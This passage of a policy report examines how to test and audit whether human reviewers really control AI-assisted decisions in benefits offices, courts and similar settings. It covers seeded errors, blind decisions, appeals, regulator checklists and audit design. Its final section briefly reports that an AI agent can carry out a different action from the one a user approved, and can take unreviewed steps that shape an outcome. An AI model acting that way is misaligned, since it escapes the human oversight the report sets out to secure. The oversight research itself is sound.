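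Results for individuals are much less certain than results for the office. If six caseworkers see ten errors each, one who catches five could have a true catch rate anywhere from 24 to 76 percent, which is too wide a range to justify a warning or a bonus. The intervals also assume that the errors are independent trials. If all 60 are misread payslips, the office learns very little about how well caseworkers catch other errors, such as missed disabilities.

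#### Protecting applicants

A planted error must never decide a real person's claim. The office could invent applicants, but an experienced caseworker may recognise a made-up file or try to telephone someone who does not exist. It could also copy closed cases, change the names and attach a wrong recommendation. Copies are probably more convincing than invented files because they contain the odd details of real life. Changing the recommendation in a live case would be more realistic still, but the office would have to hold every such decision until someone had corrected it. Holding a decision delays the payment, and a single failure to hold one could leave a family without money. Copied cases avoid that danger and are only slightly less realistic.

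To respect the caseworkers' interests, the office can tell them that it runs such tests without telling them when. It should also use a test copy of the software to follow each override to the end of the process and confirm that the correction takes effect.

#### Making the errors realistic

Airport security has used seeding longer than any other field described here. Threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, records whether the security officer notices, and gives the officer immediate feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require the technology, and that airports also use it to identify officers who detect too few threats. But some of the projected images look unrealistic.

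After decades of use, it is still unclear how well the scores measure performance. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining enough results for statistical analysis, using a large and representative library of threats, and allowing for differences in difficulty, such as how cluttered the bag is. A thesis from Basel, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, concludes that there is too little research to confirm that the data are reliable or valid. A benefits office that seeds errors should expect similar doubts about its own scores.

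Seeding errors also changes the alertness it is meant to measure. Officers detect fewer threats when threats are rare, because they become less inclined to raise an alarm, and projected images counteract this by making threats more common. In the benefits office, the effect would be small if 60 errors were added to the existing 500. If the system made only 50 errors a year, adding 60 would more than double the number the caseworker encountered. Her score might then overstate how alert she would be without the test, although the test could make her a better reviewer while it continued.

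Some errors are harder to catch than others. According to *For the record*, a review of research on AI tools that draft medical notes, doctors who review these notes may find omissions particularly difficult because they have to notice something that is not there. If the benefits office planted only false statements, such as an income figure that contradicts the payslip, it would probably overestimate how often its caseworker notices that the system has ignored a dependent child. The office can draw its planted errors from real ones that it found through rechecks and appeals, in about the same proportions, but it will still miss the kinds of error that nobody has discovered.

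*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* shows how researchers can learn from naturally occurring errors when several people review the same drafts. The researchers checked 50 AI drafts and found six omissions and one invention, in which the draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced left it in. That result is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 44 to 97 percent, and it concerns a single error. The omissions were harder to interpret. When the doctors wrote notes for those cases by hand, they left out the same item 58 percent of the time, so the researchers judged that the missing details were probably not critical to safety.

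### Deciding without the output

A seeded-error test shows whether reviewers resist bad recommendations, but not how much the system influences their decisions overall. To measure that influence, the office needs to know what reviewers would have decided without the system. In a blind parallel decision, a reviewer decides a file without seeing the system's output, which the office records. The office chooses these files at random, so that they are neither easier nor harder than the rest. It can protect applicants by sending any disagreement between the reviewer and the system to a senior colleague before the decision takes effect.

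Suppose the caseworkers decide 1,000 files without the output and 1,000 with it. They agree with the system in 82 percent of the unaided files and 98 percent of the aided ones:

shift in agreement = 98 − 82 = 16 percentage points

With samples this large, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. With 100 files in each group, it would be about 8 points.

The shift shows that the output changes decisions, but the change could be good or bad. The caseworkers might be learning from the system, which reminds them of forgotten rules and prompts them to look again, or they might be deferring to it. Overall accuracy is a poor way to tell which is happening, because deferring to a system that is right 95 percent of the time also makes people more accurate. The office has to look separately at the files where the system was right and the files where it was wrong.

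| Per 1,000 files | Without the output | With it, if they learn | With it, if they defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the system when it is right (950 files) | 790 | 950 | 931 |
| Agree with the system when it is wrong (50 files) | 30 | 30 | 49 |
| Total agreement | 82% | 98% | 98% |
| Correct decisions | 81% | 97% | 93.2% |
| Errors caught | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

Caseworkers who learn agree more often with correct recommendations, but no more often with wrong ones. Those who defer agree more often with both. In the last column, the caseworkers who defer make 20 overrides more or less at random, and accuracy still rises by 12 points. An office that measured only accuracy would see an improvement, even though these caseworkers now miss 19 of the 20 errors they would have avoided on their own.

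Real results are likely to fall between these columns. They also depend on expert rechecks to identify the 50 wrong outputs, and 50 is a small sample for estimating a catch rate. The office can reduce the cost by combining the two methods and planting known errors in both aided and unaided files. This works for unaided files because the office can record whether the caseworker reaches the right answer independently.

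*Builder, Defender, Breaker* includes among its indicators a variant that needs fewer resources, in which every reviewer records a judgement before seeing the output. Reviewers may put less effort into these judgements because they know the system's answer will soon appear. Reviewers who never see the output don't have this reason to put in less effort, but they may take unusual care if they know their file is part of a study.

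#### A trial with real judges

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial of this kind in a criminal court. After an arrest, the court decides whether to release the person on a signature alone or demand cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers calculated the recommendation for every case but randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases.

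The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases when the judge was not given it and 75.5 percent when the judge was. The 5.6-point difference, with a standard error of 2.0, was probably real but not large. The judge still went against the recommendation in about a quarter of aided cases, usually to be more lenient. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge instead chose release on a signature in 57 percent of unaided cases and 48 percent of aided ones.

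Selective labels made it hard to tell whether the shift was for the better, because nobody can observe what a person who got cash bail would have done after release on a signature. Random assignment solves part of this problem. For example, a lender might randomly split 2,000 applicants into two equal groups. Without its system, staff approve 600 of the first 1,000, of whom 540 repay and 60 default. With the system, they approve 620 of the other 1,000, of whom 570 repay and 50 default. Chance aside, both groups contain the same number of people who would repay, so approving 30 more of them means wrongly refusing 30 fewer. There are also 10 fewer defaults, so staff make 40 fewer wrong decisions with the system. The lender can work this out without knowing how many good customers it refuses in total.

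Ben-Michael and colleagues used this method and found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy with the tool's recommendations. They also found little difference between aided and unaided cases in how often the judge correctly overrode the tool. The recommendations therefore changed some decisions without evidently improving them. The judge clearly could and did depart from the recommendations, but it is less certain that the judge did so in the right cases. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it.

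The method requires that the recommendation affect people only through the decision. If a judge told a defendant that the computer had rated him likely to flee, and he behaved differently as a result, the comparison would no longer be valid. The result comes from one county and may not hold elsewhere, but it is consistent with a review of research on AI in courts. *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on decisions about pretrial release and sentencing.

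### Time, reasons and differences between reviewers

These three measures are easier to collect because offices can take them from existing records. They are weaker because they show how people review decisions but not whether the reviewers catch errors.

**Time per case** is useful as a lower limit. An office can ask competent caseworkers how quickly anyone could read the essential documents, time them doing it, and count the decisions that took less time. An average can hide rushed decisions. If a caseworker spends one minute on each of 9,000 files and 91 minutes on each of the other 1,000, her average is ten minutes, the same as if she spent ten minutes on every file. Long times are weak evidence of careful review, since a file can stay open while she answers the telephone. Short times are not always a bad sign. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people given a plain recommendation took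 29 seconds per puzzle and those who explored the evidence without one took 49, but overall accuracy was similar.

**Reasons given** are more informative if the office requires them for agreement as well as disagreement. Otherwise the office learns nothing about the 9,700 files in which the caseworker agreed. One possible measure is

share of supported reasons = reasons whose facts match the original evidence ÷ reasons checked

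An auditor would take a random sample of cases and compare each reason with the file. Even a high share of matches does not prove that the reasons led to the decisions, because the caseworker may have written them afterwards. She could also have a language model write a fluent and accurate paragraph about a payslip without looking at the payslip herself.

**Variation between reviewers** can reveal problems that an average hides. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined how much doctors changed notes that an AI system had drafted from their conversations with patients. Doctors changed 9 percent of the words in the typical note, but the averages for individual doctors ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent. Some of that variation may reflect specialty rather than diligence, since ear, nose and throat specialists changed far more than family doctors. The figures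 cover only 960 of 7,545 notes, and they don't show how many errors the doctors corrected.

An office can remove most differences between caseworkers' files by assigning them at random. If two caseworkers each get 1,000 random files and both have an underlying override rate of 3 percent, their observed rates will usually fall between about 2 and 4 percent. If one overrides 1 percent and the other 8 percent, they are applying different standards, and an applicant's result depends on which caseworker gets the file. The office still has to recheck some files to find out which caseworker is closer to being right.

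An auditor could give the same files to two caseworkers and calculate how often they agree. When overrides are rare, the agreement rate is almost always high. Two people who each override 3 percent of files at random would agree 94 percent of the time, because both would accept the AI's recommendation on nearly every file.

### Reversals on appeal

Appeals bring in people with a strong reason to find mistakes. The usual measure is

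reversal rate = decisions reversed ÷ decisions appealed

Its main weakness is that it covers only the people who appeal. The first office ends the year with 320 wrong decisions (260 missed errors and 60 false overrides). Suppose 240 of these are wrongful refusals and 80 are wrongful payments. If one in ten people who were wrongly refused files an appeal, the office will learn of 24 wrongful refusals. It will learn of none of the wrongful payments, because the people who receive them have no reason to appeal.

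A low number of appeals is ambiguous for the same reason. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not know the procedure or may fear that a complaint will count against them. It recommends testing whether the procedure is accessible, measuring how long appeals take and how often the same problem recurs, and confirming that a different person actually re-examines the case. The last check is important because an appeal officer who reads the same recommendation on the same screen may repeat the mistake, and the office would then count the failed appeal as evidence that the decision was right.

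Appeals are still worth studying one by one. The 24 successful ones would give the office real examples for its next seeded-error test.

### When a measure becomes a target

All these figures can become misleading once somebody's job depends on them. Suppose a manager notices that a caseworker never overrides the system and orders her to override 3 percent of its recommendations. The easiest way to comply is with token overrides, which the manager's report would record as an improvement in human control. If she rejects 300 recommendations at random, the number of wrong decisions rises from 500 to 770. If she instead changes the recommended payment by one euro in 300 files, she does almost no harm but catches no errors.

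A target for the catch rate alone is no safer, because a caseworker could catch about 80 percent of errors by overriding 80 percent of recommendations at random, without reading any of them. If 500 of 10,000 recommendations were wrong, she would correct about 400 errors and reject about 7,600 good recommendations.

| Measure | How to improve the figure without better review | What would reveal it |
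|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Override at random or make trivial changes | Rechecking a sample of overrides |
| Catch rate | Override far more files | The false override rate |
| Seeded-error score | Plant obvious errors or warn staff about the test | Having an outsider choose the errors and dates |
| Shift in agreement | Look up the hidden output before deciding "without" it | Access logs |
| Time per case | Leave files open | Records of which documents the reviewer opened |
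| Reasons | Use a template or a language model | Comparing the reasons with the evidence |
| Variation between reviewers | Tell everyone to stay near the average | Rechecking files from each reviewer |
| Reversal rate | Concede strong complaints before they become formal appeals | Counting informal complaints and settlements |

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from AP, the Dutch data protection authority, warns that monitoring may also make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm. It cites the Polish job centres, where one adviser recalled being told not to correct profiles by a trainer who had helped to design the profiling tool. The trainer said that the ministry would check and staff would have to explain themselves. The ministry logged changes to profiles, so an adviser who accepted a bad profile had nothing to explain. An office can avoid discouraging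 corrections by examining agreements as closely as overrides, and by using the results to change workloads, screens and training before using them to judge individuals.

Cost limits how often an office can run empirical tests. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that these tests require expertise in psychology or in how people use computers, that their results may not carry over to another setting, and that nobody has settled whether to repeat them after each software update or change of staff. They suggest starting with a checklist and testing people only where the answers are unclear. That would save money, but an office with well-written procedures and careless review could pass the checklist and never be tested. For high-stakes decisions, a small seeded-error test with 60 copied cases would be a better first step, since it takes each office about ten hours of reviewing time, plus the work of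 preparing the cases, and can detect a complete failure of review.

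## How would an audit of human decision rights be designed and enforced?

A benefits office that tests its own caseworker can plant easy errors, choose a quiet week and keep a bad result to itself. An outside audit would take those choices away. None of the EU, UK, Californian or Colorado laws that attach consequences to human review requires such an audit, so the complete procedure described here is a proposal, although most of its parts are already in use. Financial auditors test human reviews every year, large online platforms must undergo yearly independent audits, and several data protection authorities have published lists of what good human review needs.

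### Design, implementation and operating effectiveness

Auditors of companies listed in the United States examine internal controls, the procedures that prevent or detect errors in a company's accounts. Many of these controls consist of one person reviewing figures that somebody else produced. *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates these auditors, distinguishes between a control's design and its operation. A control is effective in design if it would prevent or detect serious errors when people with the necessary authority and competence carry it out as prescribed. It is effective in operation if it works as designed and the people who perform it have that authority and competence. Auditors also examine implementation, or whether the organisation has put the control in place at all, as a commentary on AI governance published by Mondaq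 notes.

At the benefits office, the design might be a procedure requiring the caseworker to compare the system's income figure with the payslip before she approves a refusal. An auditor can find some design faults on paper, such as too few staff. If a proper check takes 25 minutes, checking 10,000 files a year takes about 4,170 hours, or two and a half full-time posts, but the office has only one. The procedure is implemented if the caseworker can open the payslip from her screen and her account lets her change the recommendation. To judge operating effectiveness, the auditor must find out whether she made the comparison throughout the year and caught errors by doing so.

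Checking that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013). The Center for Audit Quality (2019) uses the same wording. Auditors should instead examine how the reviewer identifies and investigates discrepancies, what information she uses, how often she reviews, and whether she has the necessary competence and authority. They should also check what prompts her to investigate. If a caseworker looks into a file only when the system's figure differs from the payslip by more than €200 a month, she will miss every smaller error, however carefully she works.

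The PCAOB ranks four ways of gathering evidence from weakest to strongest: asking people, observing them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking people is never enough on its own to show that a control works. In the benefits office, performing the control again means having an expert decide the file from the original evidence. Auditors also must not conclude that a control works just because they found no errors in the final figures. If a benefits system is wrong in 0.5 percent of cases, an auditor who rechecks 50 decisions will find no errors about 78 percent of the time, even if the caseworker approves everything unread.

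Even financial auditors have struggled to assess human review. The PCAOB's *Observations From 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) reports that audit firms had failed to sufficiently test the design and operation of management reviews. Financial auditors also look for errors large enough to mislead investors, whereas an audit of decision rights has to set its tolerance for error by the harm to each applicant. A wrongful refusal of €600 a month may be a family's rent, even though the amount is trivial in the office's accounts.

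### The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist

In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor published a checklist that comes close to a list of audit criteria. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* is for EU institutions that want to assess their own arrangements. Its first part applies to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people, and the second to systems with operators who can overrule or suspend them. Among other things, an institution should be able to confirm that:

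- it records and analyses every override;
- each operator has a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during oversight;
- operators can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal;
- it regularly injects anomalies and measures how accurately and quickly operators respond;
- it audits a set share of decision logs, for example 10 percent, including both positive and negative outcomes; and
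- an independent third party audits the system, including the operators' role.

Under other items, more than one person should independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact. The institution should record how often the reviewers disagree and have a procedure for settling disputes. It should also periodically test how operators decide without the system.

These items cover nearly every working condition that predicted control in the experiments and in the Polish job centres. But the checklist contains almost no thresholds, so an office can tick the workload box whether it sets its maximum at 20 files per shift or 400. An office that injects 60 anomalies and finds that its operators missed 57 can still tick the box for measuring accuracy. The EDPS states that the checklist is not a formal tool for assessing compliance, and the EDPS supervises only EU institutions, so a national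 benefits office could use the checklist but would not have to.

In the checklist, the EDPS also warns that a system needing frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm is unfit for use until the institution has fixed it.

### The Dutch guidance and the tax administration

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), consulted on a draft document about meaningful human intervention in March 2025 and published the final version on 23 July 2025. Both versions cover people, technology and design, process, and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the AP says in the final version that reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out, and know enough about AI. The AP also says the interface should present data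 in context and counter automation bias. Reviewers need to have a manageable workload, be involved at a suitable point in the process, and have real authority to override. The organisation should document its policy, train its staff, and monitor measures such as the override rate.

The March draft turns these headings into questions that an auditor could ask almost word for word. For example, could reviewers make the decision without the algorithm? Must they assess a minimum number of decisions each day? Do they face negative consequences when they go against the output? AP suggested that organisations go through the process with a reviewer several times to learn how long a decision takes, and run recurring "mystery shopping" exercises in which they introduce misleading data or outputs. It also proposed that the cases for review include randomly chosen people whom the algorithm had not selected,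 so that reviewers cannot assume that everyone they see is a risk.

The draft on human oversight from the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), was explicitly not a checklist, because not every question fits every process. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that respondents asked whether the final document would be binding or advisory. AP presented it as practical help. AP's *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) adds that the document does not settle what counts as a "decision" or when a decision affects someone significantly.

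Two weeks after publishing the guidance, AP used it when supervising the Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, which had more than 100 tools for selecting tax returns and other cases for extra attention. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an explanatory note to the tax administration, reports that the Belastingdienst claimed human intervention for more than three quarters of the tools. Almost 15 percent had none, and for a small number it was unknown whether there was any. AP did not accept the claims as proof and told the Belastingdienst to investigate whether the intervention was meaningful. It warned that a decision may still count as solely automated if time pressure or an unclear system hampers the employee.

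AP asked for a plan by 1 December 2025 and said it would publish both its letter and its assessment of the plan, then check how the Belastingdienst carried it out. The Belastingdienst's response listed the concern that meaningful intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the agency could not yet show that it did. The case shows how a regulator can turn voluntary guidance into specific demands. But the Belastingdienst makes the first assessment of its own reviewers, and AP's note sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. Basic information may also be missing when an audit begins. For more than 15 percent of the tools, the Belastingdienst did not know what year it had started using them.

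### An audit of the benefits office

An audit of the benefits office could have seven steps. The table lists what each step would require and where auditors or organisations already do something similar.

| Step | Records | Access | Already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map where outcomes are fixed | Procedures, software settings, applications closed before review | Following real claims from arrival to payment | Financial audits |
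| Set criteria | Legal duties, the office's own targets, past error rates | Agreement with the body that appoints the auditor | Most audits, though the audited body often chooses its own targets |
| Sample cases | Applications, original documents, system outputs, decisions, time stamps | Freedom to draw the sample without the office's help | Most audits |
| Observe and interview | Productivity targets, bonus rules, training material | Private conversations with current and former reviewers | Financial audits, without the same need for confidentiality |
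| Test performance | Closed cases to copy, known past errors | A test copy of the software and control over errors and dates | Airport security; several regulators recommend it for AI |
| Trace overrides | Override log, payment records, letters to applicants | Systems that act on the caseworker's decision | Financial audits trace transactions in a similar way |
| Issue an opinion | Working papers from the other steps | A right to publish without the office's approval | Yearly platform audits |

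The auditor starts by following several applications through the office, using the same documents and software as the staff. Financial auditors call this a walkthrough. It may reveal that the outcome is fixed before the caseworker sees anything. Suppose an intake program closes 1,500 applications a year as incomplete, in addition to the 10,000 that reach the AI system. Some of the closed applications have an empty address field because the applicant's address is legally protected, which AP mentions as an exception that algorithms can misread. If 200 of the closures are wrong, they bring the total number of errors from 500 to 700. A caseworker who catches 240 errors has caught 48 percent of those in the files she reviews, but only 34 percent of the total.

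The criteria must be set before anyone sees the results. ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit toolkit, advises organisations to document their sampling method and size, their target accuracy and the error they will tolerate. For the benefits office, the auditor might require, for example, that reviewers catch at least 60 percent of wrong refusals and reject no more than 2 percent of correct recommendations, and that every override take effect within two working days. Setting the required catch rate is a political as well as a technical choice, because it means weighing the harm of missed errors against the cost of more reviewers.

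The auditor needs enough cases of each kind in her sample. If the caseworker overrides 3 percent of recommendations, a random sample of 300 files will contain only about nine overrides. The auditor could instead take 100 overrides, 100 refusals that the caseworker accepted, 100 payments that she accepted, and 100 applications that the intake program closed. She then weights each group by its true size when she estimates results for the whole office. The accepted refusals are the most important group to include, because those applicants lost money after a review that may not have happened.

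Observation can expose obstacles that written procedures don't mention. AP describes a manager who receives an automated warning about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that it concerns the wrong person, but has never learned how to correct the system. The auditor can ask the caseworker to override a recommendation in the test copy of the software and watch what happens. She can also ask in private whether anyone has discouraged overrides. Confidentiality is hard to promise in an office with one caseworker, because the manager will know who spoke. The auditor can also interview former staff or combine answers from several small offices before reporting them.

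For the performance test, the auditor plants errors in copied cases on dates she chooses and measures how many the caseworker catches. She then traces a sample of real overrides through to the payment records and the letters applicants received. If the caseworker changed 100 refusals to payments but 12 of those applicants were never paid, the caseworker's power to change the outcome is incomplete, regardless of how many planted errors the caseworker caught.

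The auditor's opinion should assess design, implementation and operation separately, because failures in each need different repairs. For instance, the auditor might find that the procedure is sound and the override button works, but that the caseworker caught only 18 of 60 planted errors. Allowing for chance, her true catch rate in such a test is probably between 19 and 43 percent, well below the required 60 percent. The office would then know that a new policy document will not solve the problem. Platform audits offer a model for publishing the details. For example, the audit report on the social network X (2025) lists the nature, timing and results of the auditor's test procedures.

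### Who appoints, pays and checks the auditor

The EU's Digital Services Act provides the largest working example of compulsory audits of technology companies. EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* explains that very large platforms and search engines need an independent audit at least once a year, with a clear opinion on whether they comply. Each company must verify that its auditor is capable and independent, but it also hires that auditor, since the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) defines the auditing organisation as one contracted by the audited provider.

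The companies also influence the criteria. Deloitte, an accounting firm that sells audits, reports that the final rules base the criteria on the benchmarks a platform's management uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor who finds a benchmark weak can say so in a "positive with comments" conclusion, but cannot substitute a stricter one. If the benefits office could choose its benchmark this way, it might pass the audit with only the caseworker's signatures.

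An outside assessment can miss serious problems if it measures a company against the company's own goals. The US Federal Trade Commission often requires companies that have violated people's privacy to commission assessments of this kind. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* reports that Google's assessment suggested perfect compliance for a period in which the company had lost several court rulings over its services, some of which suggested it had broken wiretapping law.

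Audits of decision rights would work better if a regulator chose the auditor from an approved list, set the criteria and charged the audited organisation a fee. The organisation could then not reward a lenient auditor with more work. This proposal covers private employers and lenders. Public bodies already have a close equivalent in national audit offices, which do not depend on the audited body for their appointment or fees.

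An approved list requires someone to decide who is qualified. In Europe, national accreditation bodies check certifiers, inspectors and testing laboratories against general international standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2025), a technical report from the European standards bodies, refers to several of these standards, including ISO/IEC 17065 for organisations that certify products and ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories. Accreditors can use them to check an auditor's impartiality and methods. An audit team for the benefits office would also need to know benefits law, read software logs and run experiments on human judgement. Few firms are likely to have all three skills.

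The PCAOB's findings about the auditors it oversees suggest that accrediting auditors before they start work is not enough. A regulator could also inspect finished audits by repeating a small part of each. If it rechecked 50 files from an audit that reported no problems and found six wrongful refusals the auditor had marked as correct, it would have reason to look at that auditor's other reports.

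### When to repeat the audit

A yearly audit would match the interval for platforms, but a fixed date gives the office time to prepare. The PCAOB tells financial auditors to vary the nature, timing and extent of their tests from year to year so that companies cannot predict them. It also treats evidence as stronger when it covers a longer period. In the benefits office, the auditor could spread the 60 planted errors over several months without announcing which months.

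Some changes should trigger a new test before the year is over. The EDPS asks institutions to re-evaluate human oversight whenever they update the system, because changing its logic can make earlier training obsolete. Financial auditors also watch for changes in the volume of work and in who performs a control. The benefits office might therefore have to tell the auditor about a new software version, a rise of more than 20 percent in files per caseworker, a new productivity target, or the replacement of most of its reviewers. A sudden fall in overrides or a rise in successful appeals would also be a reason to investigate.

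The Mondaq commentary points out that a control which depends on a trigger covers only the cases the organisation identifies. An office may not think of a staff shortage as a change to its AI system, even if a caseworker who takes over a colleague's files now has five minutes for each instead of ten. Giving the auditor automatic access to version numbers, staffing levels and case volumes would be safer than relying on the office to report them. The auditor would not have to repeat every step after each change. A software update may need only a new performance test, while a new intake program requires a new map.

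### What should follow from a failed audit

The mildest consequence of failing an audit is publication of the result, which works best when people can go elsewhere. A bank might lose customers if an audit showed that its loan officers caught only 5 percent of errors. A benefits claimant has no other office to apply to, although a published failure would give her a good argument on appeal. Publication alone may also change nothing. In 2020 independent auditors published a report that sharply criticised Facebook's record on civil rights. The German Marshall Fund notes that nothing obliged the company to act on the report, and Facebook's chief operating officer said the company would not make every change the auditors wanted.

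Fines give private companies a reason to pay for careful review, and the existing maximums are high enough to matter. They suit public offices less well because, in countries that allow such fines, the money may come out of the budget that pays for caseworkers.

Suspension stops the harm at once but can cause long delays. If the benefits office has to switch off its system and each claim then takes 25 minutes, one caseworker can decide fewer than 4,000 of the 10,000 claims in a year. The other claimants would wait, including those with valid claims. A regulator could reduce the delays by suspending only the system's refusals. The office would keep paying claims that the system recommends paying, and the caseworker would decide the others from the original documents, without seeing the recommendation.

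If an audit shows that humans do not control an organisation's decisions, the most fitting consequence is to treat those decisions as solely automated. The organisation would then lose any exemption from duties that it had because of human control. A private lender in the UK would have to tell applicants about the automated decision and let them contest it. The effect could be much greater for public bodies in the Netherlands. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, they can rarely rely on consent or a contract, so a tool that profiles people without meaningful human intervention needs specific legislation if it leads to decisions with significant effects. The European Commission has taken a similar approach to high-risk systems. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines would not let a provider escape that category by adding a person who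 cannot in fact overturn the output.

Organisations might welcome this outcome, dismiss their reviewers and offer appeals instead. Applicants would lose little if the reviewer had been catching only 3 percent of errors, and they would gain a notice explaining how the office made the decision. They would lose more if the reviewer had been catching 40 percent, so an office in that position should have a fixed period, perhaps six months, to improve before it loses the exemption. In either case, the office should reopen past refusals of the kinds its reviewer often got wrong, because penalising the office does not help the people it has already refused.

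Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, models a route that does not depend on regulators. Because a client cannot see in an output whether capable people stand behind it, a provider could promise compensation if they fail. To make the client whole on average, the promised payment L must satisfy

L ≥ v ÷ θ

where v is the value at stake and θ is the probability that the client can prove the failure. If €10,000 is at stake and the client can prove one failure in four, the provider has to promise at least €40,000. It must also have the money, and a court must be willing to enforce a payment of four times the loss. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the upkeep of human capability as a reason to do so. The idea might suit a bank that buys a reviewed credit assessment from another firm, but a benefits claimant has no contract with the office.

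### Cost, confidentiality and pressure on reviewers

The audit of the benefits office would take about 300 hours, nearly a fifth of a full-time post, or 1.8 minutes for each of the office's 10,000 decisions. This estimate assumes 40 hours for mapping, observation and interviews, 167 for rechecking 400 files at 25 minutes each, 30 for preparing 60 copied cases, ten for the caseworker to work through them, ten for tracing overrides, and 40 for writing the report. A small employer that makes 50 hiring decisions a year could not justify an audit of this size.

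Auditors can reduce the cost by running the planted-error test before rechecking files. The PCAOB notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it works. If the caseworker catches three of the 60 planted errors, her true catch rate is almost certainly below 15 percent, and the auditor can report a failure without rechecking 400 files. Employers who use the same tool could share the cost of preparing test cases, as long as each employer's own reviewers take the test. Regulators could also reserve full audits for organisations that make thousands of consequential decisions and rely on human review to escape other duties.

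Confidentiality is a manageable problem. Benefits files contain medical and financial details, so auditors should read them inside the office's own systems and take away only counts and anonymised notes. An audit of decision rights needs the system's outputs, version history and the screens that reviewers see, but rarely its source code or model weights. Vendors may still object that it would expose trade secrets, but it is less intrusive for them than an audit of the model itself. The test cases must stay secret, because a caseworker who has seen them will catch the errors from memory.

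Pressure on reviewers is the hardest of the three problems. An audit that counts every override can make people afraid to override, as the Polish advisers were. The EDPS recommends that organisations look for the causes of a failure instead of a scapegoat. AP says that reviewers should not be punished for a mistake when they go against the algorithm, but that the organisation must still be able to assess the quality of their work. An auditor can help by reporting results only for the office as a whole, so that managers don't see individual scores.

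That protection fails in an office with one caseworker, whose score is the office's score, and it can conflict with the interests of applicants. The ICO wants organisations to be able to review decisions again if, for example, there is "one rogue human reviewer". If one of six caseworkers refuses nearly everyone with a foreign surname, the auditor has to identify that person's files so that the office can reopen them. A reasonable rule would allow disclosure for deliberate misconduct and for correcting decisions, but forbid managers from using ordinary test scores for pay or discipline. Reviewers would have to trust managers to follow the rule, and building that trust may take several audits.

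### What current audits and assessments supply

No existing audit or assessment provides everything an audit of decision rights needs. The last column of the table combines the EDPS checklist with the Dutch guidance, neither of which is backed by a binding audit procedure.

| What is needed | New York bias audit | ISO/IEC 42001 certification | AI Act conformity assessment | EDPS and Dutch guidance |
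|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of every point that can fix the outcome | No, covers the tool | Possible, within the certificate's scope | Covers the provider's system, not the office's whole process | Partly: questions about where people intervene |
| Minimum catch rate | None | Only if the organisation sets one | None | Measures errors detected, without a minimum |
| Recheck of decisions, including refusals | No, compares group rates | Samples records, but need not decide cases again | No, takes place before use | Log samples with different outcomes |
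| Confidential interviews with reviewers | No | Staff interviews | No | Questions about obstacles and negative consequences |
| Test with known errors | No | Only if the organisation chooses it | Possible: the draft standard has a clause on testing for automation bias | Recommended |
| Proof that overrides took effect | No | Possible, in a sample of records | Can show that the function works, not that the office acts on it | Records and analysis of overrides |
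| Auditor whom the audited body does not choose | No | No | No, most providers assess themselves | Third-party audit recommended, method of appointment open |
| New audit when workload changes | No, yearly only | No, fixed cycle with shorter checks | No, only when the system changes substantially | Re-evaluation after system updates |
| Consequence if reviewers miss most errors | None | Correction, if the organisation had set a goal | None fixed in advance | None |

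## Do checks on single decisions work for AI agents and whole institutions?

The audit of the benefits office assumes that the system makes one recommendation per claim, which the caseworker can accept or reject. An AI agent instead pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching files, sending emails and changing records, often without waiting for a person between steps. Checking single decisions can also miss that the office as a whole has lost control of the system. Its staff may correct individual claims well while somebody else decides what the system is for and whether the office can switch it off.

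### What counts as a decision when an agent acts

Suppose the office replaces its recommendation system with an agent, and a claim arrives without the March payslip. The agent emails the applicant, gets no reply in ten days, and sends the caseworker a request to approve closing the claim as incomplete. The request is accurate, and the rules permit closure. But the agent took the email address from a four-year-old form, so the applicant never saw the message. The caseworker could find the mistake only by examining a step from ten days earlier that nobody had asked her to approve.

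*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action itself. It also cites work showing that an agent can carry out a different action from the one the user approved.

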